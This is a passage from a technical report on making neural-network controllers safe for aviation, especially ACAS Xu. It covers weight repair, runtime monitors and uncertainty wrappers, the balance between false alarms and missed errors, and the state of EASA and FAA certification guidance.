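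Safety nets do not fully solve this problem either. Christensen and colleagues trained their networks to give only the best advisory. The networks in *Towards Certification* estimate the cost of every advisory, but the verifier checked only which advisory has the lowest cost, so the weighted sums may still be wrong.

### Changing the weights

Repair removes a known error by changing the network itself. The toy network from the start of this report output A for the inputs 0.9 and 2, with scores of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. If the correct output is B, raising B's bias from −0.9 to −0.7 corrects the error by lifting B's score to 0.9.

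The new bias also raises B's score by 0.2 for every other input. For the inputs 0.86 and 2, A scores 0.72 and B's score rises from 0.54 to 0.74, so the answer changes from A to B. If A was right, the repair has created a new error. Another option is to keep the old bias and raise B's weight on the first hidden node from 2 to 2.2. This also corrects the original error and leaves the answer for 0.86 and 2 unchanged. But for the inputs 2.9 and 1.8, the first hidden node has the value 5, so the new weight adds 1 to B's score and changes the answer from A to B.

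A computer can look for a change to the weights that corrects an error with little effect on the network's other outputs. If only the last layer changes, the values of the hidden nodes stay fixed for a given input, and each score is a weighted sum of the unknown weights. In an ACAS Xu network, the last layer has 255 weights and biases. To correct the violation of property 8 at one input to N2,9, the designer looks up the table's advisory for that input and requires it to have the lowest score, which gives four linear inequalities. The designer can add similar inequalities for other inputs where the advisory should stay the same. A linear program then finds the smallest change that satisfies all the inequalities, if one exists.

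Correcting one input does not correct the whole region. In a piece of the region where no ReLU switches, the scores are weighted sums of the inputs, so requirements that hold at the piece's corners also hold inside it. But the region of property 8 is large and probably contains many such pieces. A designer could instead correct one counterexample, run the verifier again and add the next counterexample to the list of inputs to correct, although this may take many rounds. If the verifier finds a proof, the repaired network satisfies property 8, but the proof does not cover advisories outside the property's region.

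Katz and colleagues planned to retrain N2,9, but retraining changes every layer, so it can alter the advisory for any input. Training the same design again can also give different results. Christensen and colleagues trained each of their designs five times, and the number of mistakes varied between runs, especially in wider networks.

For ACAS Xu, a designer can count the errors a repair introduces by comparing the network with the table at every grid point before and after the repair. If the network has a safety net, any new errors at those points become new entries in the net. Changing the form of the inputs may also prevent some errors. Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which would eliminate the jump between −180 and 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspected that this jump caused one of their four collisions.

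### Monitoring the network in use

A runtime monitor checks the network while the system operates. If an input or output looks unsafe, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers can verify. The simpler controller may perform worse than the network in ordinary conditions, but it only has to keep the system safe. The monitor must hand over control while the simpler controller can still prevent an accident.

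Păsăreanu and colleagues propose deriving the monitor from proofs. The network acts where a verifier has proved its advisory correct, and the monitor starts a fail-safe action everywhere else. In the ACAS Xu network they studied, the 125 fully proven regions probably cover less than 6% of the input space. If encounters were spread evenly over that space, the monitor would act more than 94% of the time, and the fail-safe controller would fly most of the avoidance manoeuvres.

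A guard can act less often if it estimates the risk of error instead of requiring a proof. Jöckel and Kläs use a separate program, which they call an uncertainty wrapper, to do this for a network that reads German road signs. The wrapper considers conditions such as rain, darkness, dirt on the lens and the size of the sign in the image. Its basic version does not use the network's own confidence. The wrapper sorts the conditions into groups with a decision tree. For each group, it uses labelled images to calculate an upper limit on the error rate, at a 99.99% confidence level.

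One illustration of the wrapper shows a 50 km/h sign in three situations. The limit on the risk of error is 0.3% in dry weather within the intended area and 2.1% in moderate rain. When the satellite position is in New York, far outside that area, the limit is 100% because the wrapper has no evidence about the network's performance there.

Low limits need a lot of data. If the network makes no errors on n independent images from a group, the highest error rate p consistent with that result at 99.99% confidence satisfies

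(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.0001

With 200 images, the smallest group the researchers allowed in the basic version, p is about 4.5%. Reducing p to 0.3% takes about 3,070 images without an error. The 176,820 images in the calibration set were 28 altered versions of each of 6,315 photographs. Versions of the same photograph are not independent, so the true confidence may be lower than 99.99%. The experiment also assumed that every image came from within the intended area, so it did not test the part of the wrapper that would recognise a place outside that area, such as New York.

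Every monitor has to balance missed errors against false alarms. If a car accepts only signs with a risk below 1%, it will reject every sign in the rainy group. But the network is right at least 97.9% of the time in that group, so nearly all of these rejections are false alarms. Even if only 0.1% of checks raise a false alarm, a monitor that checks an aircraft once a second will raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, there will be about 3,600 false alarms for each dangerous error.

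False alarms lead people to weaken the protection, as Uber did with its braking delay and Ford with its rule about stationary objects. A false alarm in collision avoidance can itself be dangerous. In the tail chase that Bak and Tran found, a monitor could have rejected the turn because flying straight was safe, but the same rule would reject a necessary turn if the intruder was about to change course.

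A monitor also needs a safe fallback. A slow vehicle can often stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a stationary car on a fast road is a hazard, as the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia showed. ACAS Xu could fall back on the original table, which is trusted, but an aircraft with enough memory for the whole table would not need the network. A safety net therefore stores only the parts of the table that correct errors identified in advance.

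### What aviation regulators ask for

As of late 2026, regulators in Europe and the United States are still working out how to certify machine learning. Ordinary aviation software starts from written requirements, and engineers trace each one to code and tests. Training a neural network produces weights that nobody can trace to a requirement in this way.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in publishing detailed guidance. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning is dated 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). Under this guidance, developers should provide limits on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data, check the network against its requirements, and show that it is stable and robust throughout its intended range of use. EASA acknowledges in the paper that the limits from statistical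 theory are often too loose to be useful for large networks. In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue, which extends the guidance to AI in general. Christensen and colleagues described this issue as still open for consultation.

EASA is also preparing formal rules, which do not appear to be final yet. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026 to complete the task.

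The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap sets out the agency's plans, so following it does not by itself earn a certificate. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) calls the American and European frameworks "emerging". It recommends ways to harmonise them or, where that is impossible, to let them coexist.

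Developers are also waiting for a joint technical standard from the industry standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, numbered AS6983 (formerly ARP6983) by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It was still unpublished when Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, used a draft to plan a safety argument for ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues still call it "forthcoming" in 2026. Even after publication, developers cannot rely on the standard for certification until authorities recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance, according to *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*.

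No certified aircraft function appears to use a neural network to make safety-critical decisions. The closest examples are research projects. Christensen and colleagues cite work which found that a network that reads runway signs could fit the existing certification process up to level C. The strictest level, A, applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Christensen and colleagues say that standard methods are insufficient at levels stricter than C, and that a wrong advisory from ACAS X could be catastrophic.

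A safety net might make certification easier because authorities have already accepted the ACAS Xu table as part of a standard. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point automatically satisfies several of EASA's objectives. With every mistake stored, performance does not drop on new inputs, because rounding turns each one into a grid point that has already been checked. This is their reading of the guidance, and they report no ruling from EASA.

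*Towards Certification* is more cautious. Its full safety argument has 120 elements, and the paper rejects the ten properties of Katz and colleagues as insufficient for certification. Because even the network's agreement with the original table may not be convincing enough, the researchers also compared the complete network-based system with the table in simulated encounters.

### Cameras have no table to fall back on

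AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* reports that EASA used findings from two projects with Daedalean, a developer of camera systems for aircraft, when it drafted its first guidance on machine learning. One project studied a camera system that guides landings, and the other studied one that detects nearby aircraft.

Most of the methods that work for ACAS Xu can't be used for image recognition. HCAS has 53,792 grid points per network, and a computer can check them all. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible versions, a number with about 4.3 million digits. Nobody can list all the images that a network gets wrong, so a safety net would cover only the mistakes someone had already found. A decision diagram is made by compressing a complete table, which image recognition doesn't have. A network can be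 repaired on individual images with known labels, but without a full set of correct answers, nobody can check for all the damage the repair has done.

Monitoring is still possible, and so is proving the rest of the system separately. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The requirement for the brakes and the vehicle is

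label is red → speed reaches 0 within 3 seconds

Engineers can prove this part without analysing any images. The remaining requirement is that the network label every red light as red. A verifier can prove that requirement only for small regions around known images, so a guard has to handle all other images.

Other sensors can help detect and reduce some of the network's errors. If nearby aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, a monitor can compare the broadcasts with the camera network's detections, and developers can use the broadcasts to label training images. But the camera matters most when another aircraft is not broadcasting, and then neither is possible.
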